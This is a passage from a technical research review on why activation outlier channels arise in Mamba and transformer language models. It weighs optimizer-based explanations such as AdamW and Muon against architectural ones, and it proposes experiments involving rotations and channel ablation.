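| Position across blocks | The same residual channels recur | No pattern, because the numbering is arbitrary |
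| Training with an optimizer that favours no axis, and one gain per normalization | Alignment disappears | Alignment remains |
| Training with a shared random rotation around every block | Stream loses its outliers | Inner channels keep theirs |

Existing measurements fit both the optimizer and architecture accounts, since Pierro and Abreu found outliers that recurred in residual channels but not in inner ones. Each account could therefore hold for its own tensors, although Mamba's normalization gains could also explain the outliers in the residual channels.

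The vector δ would make a cleaner test, because the Mamba-1 architecture treats all of δ's channels alike. Two channels still stood out in Xu and colleagues' measurements of Vim-B. This points to the optimizer, though the difference is modest and appears in one block of one vision model.

The spectral explanation predicts that the residual outliers come from large singular values in W_out, the matrix that writes to the residual stream. It explains less about the gated output g, which is a product and can become large even when no single matrix has an unusually large singular value.

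There appear to be no measurements of outliers in Mamba models trained with Muon, Shampoo (a related optimizer) or rotated gradients. In the closest experiment, *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba-2 models with 130 million parameters, using Muon for the input projections, the output projections, both or neither. Muon improved the models most when it trained only the output projections. They list measurements of the loss, the number of tokens needed to reach it and the singular values of the weights, but not of activations.

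Measuring activations in these Mamba models would be useful but would only partly test the optimizer account, because AdamW still trained their embeddings and separate normalization gains. Park and colleagues found that kurtosis in their transformer stayed high until they had dealt with both. The Mamba models would therefore probably keep some outliers even if the optimizer account is correct.

If the outliers in inner channels survived training with Muon, that would support the architectural account. Shrinkage would be harder to interpret, because Muon restrains the largest singular values of the projections. That alone might make the inner values smaller, without showing what had aligned the outliers with single channels.

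Dong and colleagues provide the closest evidence from training a recurrent model. They tracked gated linear attention and a Qwen3 transformer, both trained with AdamW. Between steps 400 and 5,400, large values drifted from channel to channel, and by step 15,000 they had settled in a few fixed channels. This happened both at inputs from the residual stream and at the output projection. Because the optimizer was the same throughout, the experiment cannot show whether the optimizer or the architecture is responsible. Su and colleagues also kept the optimizer fixed in their training experiments on hybrid models.

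Dong and colleagues also identify an architectural source of large values that probably matters less in Mamba. Gated linear attention computes its decay with a log-sigmoid function, and it needs an input of about −120 to clear the state. Mamba computes its decay as exp(ΔA), where Δ = softplus(a). With A = −1, an input of a = 7 reduces the state to 0.1% of its value in one step.

Elhage and colleagues' shared rotation would allow a less demanding test than a new optimizer. The rotation would go around each Mamba block, leaving the convolution, scan and gate unchanged, and the normalization would need a single gain shared by all channels. Caples and Neuhaus trained their 12-million-parameter transformer with Adam in under 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100, so a Mamba model of similar size should be practical to train.

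### Privileged axes without outliers, and outliers without meaning

A privileged basis makes outliers on single channels possible but does not guarantee them. A 7-billion-parameter transformer trained with AdamW had a peak kurtosis below 10 with He and colleagues' redesigned block, compared with over 600 with the standard block, at about the same loss. *TWEO* reports that adding a term to the training loss reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20 without changing the architecture.

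Axes that the architecture privileges do not necessarily produce outlier channels. Nrusimha and colleagues found few outlier channels at the input to the down-projection, where every channel has just passed through its own nonlinear function. Because they averaged over tokens, they could have missed spikes at particular tokens, but not channels that were large throughout. Mamba's filters and gates therefore do not by themselves explain why some inner channels become outliers and most do not.

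Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier channels are artefacts of the optimizer and do not represent any feature of the text, because the same channels are large for every input. Elhage and colleagues' rotated transformers performed just as well without outliers in the residual stream, which supports part of this view.

Research on word frequency suggests that a constant channel can still be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that outlier channels make models more likely to predict frequent tokens. In Pythia-12B, many of these channels appeared from step 3,000, and from then on removing them lowered accuracy, though only slightly at first. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) had already linked outliers to frequency in BERT. Two of BERT's outlier channels became important at different stages of training, so they may have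 served different functions.

A residual channel with the same value at every token would reveal nothing about the particular text, but removing it could still make predictions worse. Leaving aside the final normalization, channel j adds r_j E_wj to the score of word w in the prediction layer, where r_j is the channel's value and E_wj is the word's weight for that channel. If r_j is constant, each word receives a fixed bonus, which the model could use to favour common words. A rotated model could store the same bonus along any other direction, so the bonus would not need to sit on a single channel to be useful.

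Nobody appears to have looked for this effect in Mamba. A direct test would be to zero a recurring residual channel and count how often the model still predicts common words. The effect is less likely for an inner channel, because its contribution passes through W_out and usually through later blocks before it reaches the prediction layer.
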